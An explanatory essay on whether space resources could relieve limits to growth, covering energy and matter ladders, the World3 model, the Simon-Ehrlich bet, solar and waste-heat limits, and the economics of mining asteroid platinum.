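# Space resources and the long-run limits to growth

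## Stocks, flows and the scale of what lies off Earth

Space resources are the materials and energy beyond Earth that people could use. They include metals and water in asteroids, rock and ice on the Moon, sunlight that misses every planet and, in the very long run, the matter and light of other stars. Writers on the subject ask whether any of these resources could ease shortages on Earth, and how much of the universe a human civilisation could ever use.

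The Space Review's *The limits to growth and the turn to the heavens* recounts how interest in the idea has risen and fallen with commodity prices. In the 1970s the oil shocks and the Club of Rome's report *Limits to Growth* made scarcity a public worry. G. Harry Stine responded with *The Third Industrial Revolution*, a book that described mining asteroids and moving manufacturing into orbit. Stine expected launch costs to fall to around $150 a pound by 1990, adjusted for inflation. The Space Shuttle never came near that figure, and raw materials grew cheaper. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Paul Ehrlich, the author of *The Population Bomb*, that the prices of five metals would drop within ten years, and Simon won. Copper then rose from 70 cents a pound in 2002 to over $3 a few years later, and interest in space mining returned. Ten years of prices are evidently a poor guide to how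 much metal is in the ground.

### Stocks, flows and doubling times

A stock is a fixed quantity that shrinks with use, such as copper ore. A flow, such as sunlight, arrives at a certain rate whether or not anyone uses it. If consumption of a stock rises every year, the stock eventually runs out. Using a flow doesn't deplete it, but consumption can rise only until it takes everything that arrives.

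The size of a mineral stock depends on what one counts. Reserves are deposits worth mining at today's prices and with today's methods, while resources also include deposits that may become worth mining. *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, puts world reserves at 200 billion tonnes of ore containing 87 billion tonnes of iron, and world resources at more than 900 billion tonnes of ore containing more than 260 billion tonnes of iron. The gap is proportionally wider in the United States, which has 2.7 billion tonnes of iron in reserves and about 27 billion in resources. Most of the American ore is taconite, a low-grade rock that producers must concentrate and bind into lumps before selling it. A higher price or a better method turns resources into reserves. Producers can now recover hematite, an iron mineral, from waste basins left by earlier mining.

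Mines produced ore containing 1.6 billion tonnes of iron in 2025. Reserves would last about 54 years at that rate, or about 33 if output grew by 3 percent a year. If all 260 billion tonnes became worth mining, the stock would triple and last about 163 years at constant output, or about 60 with 3 percent growth. Tripling the stock therefore adds more than a century if output stays constant, but only 27 years if it grows. The 3 percent rate is only an illustration, since world output was flat between 2024 and 2025. Steelmakers also melt scrap, so iron, unlike burnt oil, remains available after its first use.

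The doubling time of a growing quantity is roughly 70 divided by its annual percentage growth rate, which gives 23 years at 3 percent and 35 years at 2 percent. Under steady growth, people consume about as much in each doubling time as in all the time before it. A stock ten times larger therefore lasts only a little more than three doubling times longer if consumption keeps growing at the same rate.

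### A ladder of power

Power is energy per unit of time, measured in watts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts). The figure covers only commercially traded fuels, so it excludes the firewood that households gather for themselves. Supply rose by 1.7 percent in 2025 and by an average of 1.4 percent a year over the preceding decade. At 1.4 percent a year, it doubles in about 50 years.

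*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) uses a faster average growth rate for energy use, about 2 percent a year over the whole industrial era. But its starting figure for 1800, about 6,000 terawatt-hours a year (0.7 terawatts), implies a rate closer to 1.5 percent, given today's total. The economy has grown faster than either rate. According to the Energy Institute, energy demand grew sixfold over the past 75 years while the world economy grew fourteenfold, so a limit on energy would not necessarily limit economic output to the same extent.

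The next larger energy flow is the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) gives the fraction that Earth intercepts as (r/2R)², where r is the planet's radius and R its distance from the Sun. This comes to about one part in 2.2 billion, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect roughly three tenths of that, which leaves about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts for Earth to absorb. Nearly all the sunlight that misses Earth leaves the solar system unused.

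Figures for the Milky Way's starlight are rougher. Vidal and colleagues use 10 billion Sun-like stars as the standard for a galaxy, or about 4 × 10³⁶ watts. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) uses 4 × 10³⁷ watts, the equivalent of 100 billion Suns. A round figure of 10³⁷ watts lies between the two.

| Rung | Power in watts | Multiple of present use | Doublings from present use |
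|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight absorbed by Earth | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 6,000 | 13 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion | 44 |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | about 10³⁷ | about 5 × 10²³ | 79 |

The last column is surprising because thirteen doublings at 2 percent a year take only about 450 years, which is short compared with recorded history. The table does not predict dates, though, because the timing depends heavily on the growth rate. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* extrapolates from 2007 at several growth rates and finds that humanity would match the Sun's output in 2873 at the fastest and in 21272 at the slowest. Nearly all used energy also ends up as waste heat, which a planet has to radiate away.

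In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by the power they use. Type I uses power on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star, and Type III on the scale of a galaxy. Later writers added a formula for the values in between. In the version that Vidal and colleagues use, the index is K = 2 + (1/10) log₁₀(P/L), where P is the civilisation's power and L is the Sun's output. A rise of 0.1 in K means ten times as much power, and a rise of 1 means ten billion times as much. Humanity is at about 0.67, and if its power use keeps growing at the rate it has since 1975, it will reach Type I around the year 2500.

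The Kardashev scale is best treated as a set of labels, and its decimals deserve little trust. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, put humanity at 0.7276. Their choice of a round 10¹⁶ watts for Type I is enough to explain the difference from estimates that use a ten-billionth of the Sun's output, so their figure does not imply much higher energy use. They expect 0.7474 by 2060, an increase of two hundredths that represents nearly 60 percent more energy use. The definition of Type I is also unsettled. Kardashev thought that Earth had already reached it in 1964, while later authors usually reserve it for a civilisation that uses roughly all the sunlight its planet receives.

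### A ladder of matter

Iron is a convenient measure for matter too, because building large structures in space would take a great deal of it. Earth's reserves contain 87 billion tonnes, by Tuck's figure. The astrophysicist Martin Elvis estimates that the asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter contains about 10 million times as much, which would be close to 10¹⁸ tonnes. The whole belt has a mass of only about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes, and much of it is stone, so it is safer to treat the ratio as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

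The comparison also sets all the iron in the belt against Earth's reserves, which are only the small part of Earth's iron that is profitable to mine now. The planet's crust is about 5 percent iron by mass and holds roughly 10¹⁸ tonnes, about as much as Elvis finds in the belt. Most of the crust's iron is in ordinary rock that no one would smelt, but so is much of the asteroid iron. The belt's advantage may be that its iron is already outside Earth's gravity.

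The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, has ten times the mass of the asteroid belt according to Elvis, who adds that this would allow only about three more doublings. Mercury, at 3.3 × 10²⁰ tonnes, has about 140 times the mass of the asteroid belt, and most of that is its iron core. All the planets together have a mass of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ tonnes, about 8,000 times that of Mercury. But Jupiter and Saturn make up more than nine tenths of this total, and they consist mainly of hydrogen and helium, which could be used as fusion fuel if fusion can be made to work on that scale, but not as structural material.

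### Delta-v and launch price

Engineers measure the effort of a space journey by delta-v, the total change of speed it requires, rather than by distance, because a spacecraft coasts most of the way. Green Launch's *Cost Per Pound to Orbit*, a launch company's guide, gives about 9.4 kilometres per second for an orbit 400 kilometres up, and more than 12 for the elongated transfer orbit from which satellites climb to geostationary height. A rocket also has to lift the propellant it will burn later, so the amount it needs grows much faster than the delta-v.

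Launch price, the price of putting one kilogram into low Earth orbit, expresses this in money. *Starship's real test may begin after launch* (Galinger, 2026) reports a fall from about $54,500 in the Shuttle era to about $2,700 with SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9. According to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*, the company's share prospectus uses a lower starting figure, citing NASA data for a drop from an average of $18,500 to the same $2,700. SpaceX expects the much larger Starship to cut the historical average by as much as 99 percent. A cut of that size would bring the price to about $185 a kilogram, or $84 a pound, well below even Stine's forecast for 1990.

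Stine's example is a reason for caution, but Starship has already come closer to fulfilling its promises than the Shuttle ever did. It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026. On November 14 the launch tower caught the returning spacecraft in its mechanical arms, as Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports, although the booster missed its planned return and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX has not yet recovered both stages at the tower on the same flight. Lower launch costs also don't necessarily lead to lower prices. SpaceX routinely lands and reflies its Falcon 9 boosters, yet Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* reports that the list price rose from $70 million in 2025 to $74 million in 2026. That buys 5.5 tonnes to geostationary transfer orbit, or about $13,500 a kilogram.

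### Three uses of off-world resources

Iron ore sold for about $99 a tonne, or ten cents a kilogram, at the Chinese port of Tianjin in the first nine months of 2025. Asteroid iron landed on Earth would have to compete with that price. The same iron used in orbit would compete with metal that costs $2,700 a kilogram to launch, about 27,000 times the price of the ore. Whether an off-world resource is worth having therefore depends heavily on where people plan to use it, and proposals differ on this without always making it clear.

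Some proposals would bring goods to Earth. The usual candidate is platinum, because it is worth so much for its weight. Others would beam down electricity from solar collectors in orbit. A second group would use the resources in space, in place of activity on Earth. A data centre in orbit sends down only information, but it spares land and power on the ground if it replaces one that a company would otherwise have built there. Stine's programme combined the two approaches, with metals from the asteroids and factories in orbit.

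Still other proposals would support a larger civilisation elsewhere. Elvis mentions Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's goal of a trillion people living mostly in space cities. Such cities could consume all the iron in the asteroid belt without adding to the supply on Earth. Space resources can relieve scarcity on Earth only if goods are brought back or activity moves off the planet. We cannot judge the benefit of either from an estimate of how much the solar system contains without also knowing how that benefit would reach Earth.

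The most common argument for going into space leaves open whether the people who stay on Earth would be any better supplied. The Space Review's article argues that energy production growing at 2 percent a year rises roughly eightfold in a century (closer to sevenfold, in fact), that no single planet can accommodate such growth forever, and that humanity must eventually draw on the solar system "if humanity is to go on expanding". The arithmetic is sound enough, but the conclusion depends on the "if", so the argument establishes only that endless expansion needs more than one planet.

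## What Earth can still supply

How soon a growing economy would need resources from space depends on how much Earth can still supply. The best-known attempt to estimate this is the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), for which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model called World3. The model simulated population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100.

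### The World3 runs

The team lumped all minerals and fuels into a single resource and assumed that the amount remaining in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. In the model, a larger population has more children and a larger stock of factories builds more factories, so both grow exponentially. As the resource runs down, industry has to use more of its capital to extract each unit. In the "standard run", which continued past trends, this eventually leaves too little investment to replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output collapses, farms lose the fertiliser and machines they depend on, and the death rate rises.

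The team then made the assumptions more generous, mostly by adding one improvement to another.

| Assumptions | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also three quarters less new material per unit of output | Pollution |
| Also three quarters less pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| Also doubled crop yields | Pollution |
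| Perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| Both doubled yields and perfect birth control | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution together |

Growth ended before 2100 in every one of these runs. The team avoided a collapse only by also holding population and capital roughly constant.

Much of this follows from how technology enters the model. Each improvement takes effect once, in 1975, while industry goes on growing. In the run with doubled crop yields, industry emits a quarter as much pollution per unit of output, but output soon quadruples. If technology had improved every year, the result would have depended on whether it improved faster than industry grew. Economists who criticised the report expected technology to keep improving, because scarcity raises prices and gives people a reason to look for alternatives.

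Several researchers have since compared the runs with what happened. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, used data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Turner also corrected the common misconception that the 1972 team had predicted a collapse by 2000. Gaya Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), found a closer match with two other runs. One has doubled resources and ends in a pollution crisis, and the other has very rapid technical progress and only a moderate decline. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2020), Herrington explains that welfare in the standard run stops rising around 2020 and collapse begins around 2030. The runs diverge clearly only after 2020, so a good match with earlier data is weak evidence of which run the world is following.

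In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) varied 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight data series covering up to 50 years, which reduced the overall error by 18 percent compared with the standard run. The recalibrated model starts with 30 percent more resources but still collapses between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion.

That date is doubtful, and Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing. They had no measure of the world's remaining resources, so they used fossil fuel consumption, which shows how fast people are using a stock but not how much is left. Their best fit also sets labour force participation at 102 percent, which is impossible and suggests that some parameters were distorted to compensate for faults elsewhere in the model. World energy supply was still rising in 2025. I would take from World3 the general point that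 growth can overshoot a limit when the response comes late, and give its dates very little weight.

### The bet on five metals

Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich used prices to test scarcity in a wager whose terms are set out in Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025). Ehrlich chose a basket of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men put $200 on each metal. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's price, adjusted for inflation, rose between September 1980 and September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay if it fell. The basket lost $576 of its $1,000 value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for the difference.

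The prices of tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60 percent, and that of copper by about 20 percent. Nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper, and both would have risen in price if the bet had ended a year earlier. Ritchie also worked out who would have won on each metal in all the other decades since 1900. The wins split almost evenly, so the outcome of any single ten-year bet depends a lot on luck.

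The longer record is better evidence, and it favours Simon. Ritchie finds that the real prices of these metals are not much different from those in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Copper production has grown by an average of about 3 percent a year for more than a century without a lasting rise in price. However, a price reflects the cost of producing the next tonne, not how many tonnes remain. Mining has kept up with five doublings of copper demand, but that doesn't establish that it would keep up with another ten.

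### How a stock lasts longer

The Club of Rome report gives a formula for how long a stock lasts when use grows, T = ln(rs + 1)/r, where s is the number of years it would last at constant use and r is the annual growth rate. Chromium reserves in 1970 would have lasted 420 years at constant use, but 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. At that growth rate, five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years. For copper, the formula gave 21 years, or 48 with five times the reserves.

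Both projected dates for copper running out have passed. The report listed 308 million tons of copper reserves, and the US Geological Survey now lists 980 million tonnes, despite more than fifty years of mining since. Reserves of nickel, tin and zinc are also larger than in 1970. The arithmetic was correct, but reserves are a poor measure of the whole stock because companies look for new ore only a limited time before they need it.

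Better extraction methods helped lower metal prices. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes copper's fall in price during the 1980s to a new way of extracting the metal, which producers had previously obtained from copper sulphide. But poorer ore costs more to process. Miners already dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and the crushing takes far more energy than the chemical processing. The geologist Thomas Lovering, whom the Club of Rome report quotes, estimated that extracting metal from ordinary granite would leave at least 2,000 tonnes of waste per tonne of metal. Greater efficiency can offset only some of the extra energy needed, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum.

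Substitution moves demand from a scarce material to a more common one. Power companies already use aluminium instead of copper in overhead lines, and manufacturers could also use it in motor windings, though the motors would be about 1.3 times as large. The 1972 team modelled this response separately for chromium, with rising prices leading users to economise and switch to other metals. A supply that would have lasted 400 years at a constant rate of use lasted 125 years in this model, and use declined gradually instead of stopping at its peak. Energy itself has no substitute, although one source of energy can replace another.

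Recycling could supply a constant economy with metal almost indefinitely if losses were small, but it does much less for a growing one. If metal use rises by 3 percent a year and products last 30 years, today's scrap comes from the smaller output of 30 years ago, and even perfect recycling covers only 41 percent of today's demand. In the chromium example, recycling every tonne from 1970 onward would have delayed the shortage from 95 years to 235.

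### How far ground solar could grow

With enough energy, people can process poorer ore and recycle more of what they discard, so the supply of energy matters more than that of any single metal. In 2026 Damon Binder estimated how fast the economy, including its energy supply, could grow if robots and AI did all the work. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and added the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then calculated how quickly all the machines together could reproduce themselves if people reinvested all their output. He found that with present manufacturing methods, the economy could double in roughly a year.

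Energy is the tightest constraint in this calculation. An economy running on fossil fuels could double in about seven months, compared with about seventeen months for one running on today's solar panels. But Binder estimates that building the machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most oil reserves. Coal is far more plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

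Solar panels are slower because of their energy payback time, the time they take to produce the energy used to build them. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all the output goes into making more panels, the growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, so the doubling time is at least 0.69 times the payback time. Today's large silicon installations have a payback time of about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years.

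Binder designed a system to last one year instead. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, sealed inside. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would carry it 1,000 kilometres. The payback time for the whole system is about ten days. The doubling time, which also accounts for the factories and the time it takes to build them, is 16 days. Other versions of the design double in 9 to 23 days, or up to about a month if materials have to wait between steps.

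He also calculated how much material the system would need at four sizes and compared these amounts mainly with the US Geological Survey's 2026 figures. The smallest size, 18 terawatts, is close to present world energy supply. The largest, 6 petawatts (6,000 terawatts), would cover all land. The table gives amounts in millions of tonnes.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
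|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | no figure |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
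| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |

Demand for caesium and iodine would exceed reserves at around 100 terawatts, about five times present energy use. Neither shortage looks decisive, because seawater contains iodine and Binder expects that designers could do without caesium. Demand for tin and nickel would exceed reserves below 1 petawatt. Demand for copper would be just within reserves at 1 petawatt and would exceed known resources between 1 and 6 petawatts. At 6 petawatts, there would also be little land left to cover.

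The table covers only a single build, which is a serious omission for a system that must be rebuilt every year. At 1 petawatt, losing 5 percent of the copper in each rebuild would use up 44 million tonnes a year. A long-lived system would avoid most of that loss but would grow more slowly. Land is also a tighter constraint than the last column suggests. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder expects from a sunny site, 1 petawatt would take up 25 million square kilometres, a sixth of all land. The full 6 petawatts would take up all of it, leaving none for growing food.

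The doubling time is also the least certain part of the estimate. Nobody makes these panels on a commercial scale, and researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year. Binder relied on Anthropic's model Claude to size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build. But his check using equipment from today's factories still gives a doubling time of 32 days, which suggests the result does not depend on unusually light machinery. More importantly, he calculated only how fast energy supply could grow if nothing else held it back. He thinks robots and computer chips might multiply more slowly than panels because of their long supply chains. People would also need some reason to want so much more output.

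### The waste-heat limit

Even if metals and land were unlimited, waste heat would still limit energy use on Earth, because the planet must get warmer to radiate more heat to space. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, the heat it produced would rival the energy arriving from the Sun in less than 200 years.

Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so 510 terawatts of waste heat, spread evenly, would add 1 watt per square metre. Present energy use of 19 terawatts adds about 0.04. The greenhouse gases that people have added so far trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would trap a little under 4 watts per square metre. Waste heat would match that at about 2,000 terawatts, roughly 100 times present energy use.

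Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam turn this into a temperature in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. For small changes, the fractional rise in surface temperature is

ΔT/T ≈ Q / ((1 − A)S),

where Q is the added heat per square metre, A is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects (0.3) and S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). With T at 288 kelvin, 4 watts of added heat raises the temperature by 1.2 °C. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Climate scientists expect about 3 °C from a doubling of carbon dioxide once they include these, so the real warming from waste heat would probably be greater too.

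Balbi and Lingam consider two warming thresholds. A rapid rise of about 6 °C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and a rise of about 42 °C would cause Earth to begin losing its water to space. By their full formula, energy use would reach the first threshold at about 10,000 terawatts and the second at about 88,000. If it grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach these levels in about 630 and 850 years. They also calculate that a civilisation confined to its planet could get no further than 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale. This ceiling looks too low, because 0.9 on the version of the scale they use means 1,000 terawatts, which by their formula would warm Earth by only about 0.6 °C.

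Energy sources differ greatly in how much heat they add to Earth. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up. A fusion plant that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts of heat for every watt of electricity it delivered. Power beamed down from orbit also adds heat, because it comes from sunlight that would have missed Earth. Wind turbines and dams, by contrast, draw on energy that Earth has already received from the Sun.

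Solar panels on the ground add heat only if they are darker than the surface they cover. The ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight and warmed up anyway. A panel turns some of that energy into electricity, which becomes heat when it is used. Balbi and Lingam show that panels that absorbed all the light and converted all of it to electricity would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied, because Earth now reflects 30% of sunlight.

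Real panels can do worse than this because they convert only part of the sunlight they absorb. Binder's panels would deliver 40 watts per square metre from an average of 200 watts of sunlight. A panel that reflects 10 percentage points less light than the ground adds 20 watts of heat, or half a watt for each watt delivered. The added heat equals the electricity delivered on bright desert sand, where the difference is 20 points, and falls to zero on ground as dark as the panel. Covering all land with panels 10 points darker than the surface would add nearly 6 watts per square metre averaged over the globe, more than doubling carbon dioxide would. Generating the same 6 petawatts with fusion would add about 29 watts per square metre.

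People could offset waste heat by reflecting more sunlight, and Balbi and Lingam mention doing so with particles in the atmosphere or sunshades in space. Each watt reflected cancels a watt of waste heat, although a sunshade would leave less light for solar panels. The alternatives they discuss are to stop increasing energy use or to move some of it off the planet.

### Limits over decades and over centuries

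The amount of metal in the ground is unlikely to stop growth in the next few decades. Shortages will still occur, because new mines take years to open and demand for a particular metal can rise faster than they can supply it. Binder expects the machinery needed per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc to double or triple over the first several doublings of the economy. That would raise costs, but he finds that it would slow even a very fast-growing economy only slightly. Fossil fuels are the more serious problem over this period, because the carbon dioxide from burning them is already warming the planet and finding new deposits would not help.

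The physical limits on clean energy are much further off. If energy use keeps growing at its recent 1.4 percent a year, it will reach 100 terawatts, where caesium and iodine reserves run short, in about 120 years. It will reach 2,000 terawatts, where waste heat from fusion or other new sources would cause as much warming as a doubling of carbon dioxide, in about 335 years. Even these dates may be too early, because growth can slow. Energy use was growing by 3.4 percent a year when the Club of Rome published its report, and extrapolating that rate would have put the limits far sooner.

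Automation could bring these limits much closer. Going from 19 terawatts to 2,000 takes fewer than seven doublings. Binder calculates a doubling time of seventeen months for an automated economy with today's solar panels, so this would take about ten years. At 16 days per doubling, it would take less than four months. I doubt that growth would continue at either pace for that long, but if it did, waste heat would become a practical problem within the lifetimes of people alive today. Metal from asteroids would not relieve it, and energy brought to Earth from space would make it worse.

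## Bringing asteroid platinum to Earth

Earth is unlikely to run short of metal in the next few decades, but proposals to fetch more from asteroids are almost as old as spaceflight. In 1962 Lyndon Johnson, then US vice president, predicted that people would someday bring an asteroid close to Earth to supply factories with billions of dollars' worth of metal (Russell and Mokal 2024, *Heavy Metal*). Most current plans concern the platinum-group metals: platinum, palladium, rhodium, ruthenium, iridium and osmium. These dissolve readily in molten iron, so most of Earth's share sank into the core early on. Metallic asteroids are probably core fragments from smaller bodies that melted in the same way and later broke apart. Platinum sells for tens of thousands of dollars a kilogram, and carmakers already buy it for catalytic converters, so a miner would not have to create a market.

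### The rocket equation

The rocket equation gives the amount of propellant a journey needs:

m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ),

where m₀ is the spacecraft's mass before it burns its propellant, m₁ is its mass afterwards, Δv is the delta-v and vₑ is the speed at which exhaust leaves the engine. Each extra kilometre per second multiplies the starting mass by the same factor.

An engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. Reaching a few near-Earth asteroids from low Earth orbit takes about the same delta-v, or change in velocity. The ratio of starting mass to final mass is then e, or about 2.7, so a spacecraft that starts at 100 tonnes arrives with 37. *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (Elvis, 2013) gives a delta-v of 6.65 kilometres per second for the median known near-Earth asteroid, which leaves only 23 tonnes. If the empty tanks and engines weigh 10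 tonnes, the extra delta-v of about 2 kilometres per second roughly halves the payload, from 27 tonnes to 13.

The return trip matters even more, because a successful miner brings back more mass than it took out. A metallic asteroid 100 metres across might have a mass of 2.36 million tonnes. If the burn for home has to change velocity by 1 kilometre per second, moving the whole asteroid would use about 590,000 tonnes of propellant. Moving only the 24 tonnes of platinum-group metals that Elvis expects it to contain would use about 6 tonnes, plus some for the spacecraft. The miner therefore has to refine the metal at the asteroid.

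Refining takes a lot of power. Elvis cites an estimate of 10 megawatts to extract 20 tonnes a year, or about 4,400 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. On Earth, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a kilogram would cost about $440, less than 1 percent of the metal's value. At an asteroid, the miner would have to bring the power plant, and in 2013 engineers considered 40 kilowatts a lot for a solar-electric spacecraft.

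### How many asteroids are worth mining

Miners use the word "ore" only for material they can extract at a profit. Elvis estimates the number of ore-bearing near-Earth asteroids by multiplying five factors:

N_ore = P_type × P_rich × P_acc × P_eng × N(>M_min).

He applies the formula to platinum-group metals, for sale on Earth, and to water, for use as propellant in space.

| Factor | Platinum-group metals | Water |
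|---|---|---|
| P_type: share of asteroids of the right type | 4% (metallic) | 10% (carbon-rich) |
| P_rich: share of those that are rich enough | 50% | 31% |
| P_acc: share within a delta-v of 4.5 km/s | 2.5% | 3% |
| P_eng: chance that extraction is practical | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Smallest diameter worth mining | 100 m | 18 m |
| N(>M_min): asteroids at least that large | 20,000 | 10 million |
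| N_ore: ore-bearing asteroids | about 10 | about 9,000 |

The cost of a mission sets the minimum size of an asteroid worth mining. Most interplanetary missions cost around a billion dollars, and an asteroid with 24 tonnes of platinum-group metals holds $1.2 billion worth at $50,000 a kilogram. One half as wide holds an eighth as much, worth $150 million. Much smaller asteroids are worth mining for water, which is about 20,000 times more concentrated in the asteroids that have it, but Elvis valued water at $5,000 a kilogram in low orbit, more than it now costs to launch it from Earth.

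The Californian mining company AstroForge says on its website that about 300,000 metal-rich asteroids are within reach. Elvis's first two tests give a similar figure. One asteroid in 50 passes them, which leaves 200,000 of the 10 million that are at least 20 metres across. His tests for size and accessibility reduce the number to ten.

The estimate of ten accessible asteroids with platinum ore may still be too high. Elvis treats his results as upper limits because he leaves the engineering factor at 1. He also bases the 2.5 percent for accessibility on asteroids smaller than the ones he is counting. Among known asteroids wider than 100 metres, only 0.1 percent can be reached with a velocity change of 4.5 kilometres per second or less, which would reduce the expected number from ten to 0.4. The water estimate may have the same problem, because surveys tend to find small asteroids only when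 their orbits are similar to Earth's. With better propulsion, however, a spacecraft capable of a velocity change of 6.2 kilometres per second could reach 10 percent of the larger asteroids, including about 40 with platinum ore.

### How much metal the asteroids contain

Cannon, Gialich and Acain (2023), in *Precious and structural metals on asteroids*, used meteorite data to check how rich asteroid metal is in platinum-group metals. Earlier estimates relied on iridium measurements alone and assumed that the other platinum-group metals rose in proportion to iridium. Newer measurements show that platinum, ruthenium and rhodium level off where iridium is high, and that palladium falls. Cannon and his colleagues repeatedly sampled the data for each group of iron meteorites, using the measured trends to fill gaps.

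The median meteorite contained 41 parts per million of platinum-group metals, compared with 3.9 for deposits on Earth. The richest contained about 230, well below earlier estimates of 300 to 700. Even so, almost every iron meteorite was richer than any of the Earth deposits in the comparison. Elvis's assumption of 10 parts per million therefore looks cautious for pure metal. At the median grade, a solid metal asteroid of the mass he considers would hold 96 tonnes instead of 24.

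But such asteroids may not exist. Telescope and radar studies suggest that most "metallic" asteroids are mixtures of metal and rock, and an asteroid that is half rock has roughly half the grade. Cannon and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper values. They add that nobody can determine an asteroid's grade from a distance, so a miner would have to visit it before knowing whether the trip was worthwhile. AstroForge, whose chief executive is Gialich, funded the study, which makes the lowered estimates more persuasive than the favourable comparison with Earth.

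The study compared 83 elements and found only 11 whose concentrations in at least one kind of meteorite approach or exceed those in ores on Earth. These include iron, nickel and cobalt, but the world uses so much of them that Cannon and his colleagues rule out bringing them to Earth. That leaves the platinum group as the only likely export.

### What a mission would have to earn

Hein, Matheson and Fries (2018), in *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining*, write the profit from one mission as

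P = m[f·t·r·p − (c + l)] − o.

Here m is the mass of the spacecraft and f is its throughput, the kilograms of rock it processes each second per kilogram of its own mass. It mines for a time t and recovers a fraction r of the rock as platinum, which sells at a price p. The costs are c for building each kilogram of spacecraft, l for transporting it and o for operations.

Their conservative case has a 150-kilogram spacecraft that costs $1 million a kilogram to build and mines for 100 days. At 10 parts per million and $70,000 a kilogram for platinum, it brings home about 4.5 tonnes, worth $318 million. Construction, transport and operations come to about $166 million. The mission makes roughly $150 million, so the venture needs five or six missions to recover the $818 million it spent on development. (The paper's table lists a much smaller haul, but its profit fits only the larger one.)

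To achieve this, the spacecraft has to process its own mass in rock every three seconds. At Cannon's median grade, it would have to do so about every 12 seconds, which is still extremely fast for a machine that must also collect the rock and refine the metal. If throughput falls by half, revenue drops to $159 million and each mission loses money. The spacecraft must also carry home 30 times its own mass. Hein and his colleagues assume it does this with solar or electric sails, which need no propellant because they get thrust from sunlight or the solar wind.

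Reusing the spacecraft saves the cost of building and launching another one, but the company has to wait for it to return. Disposable spacecraft launched twice as often do about as well. Replacing the 150-kilogram spacecraft with ten small ones helps more, since the company then only has to develop a 15-kilogram design. With platinum at $30,000 a kilogram, using ten small spacecraft is the only version of the conservative case that breaks even within ten years.

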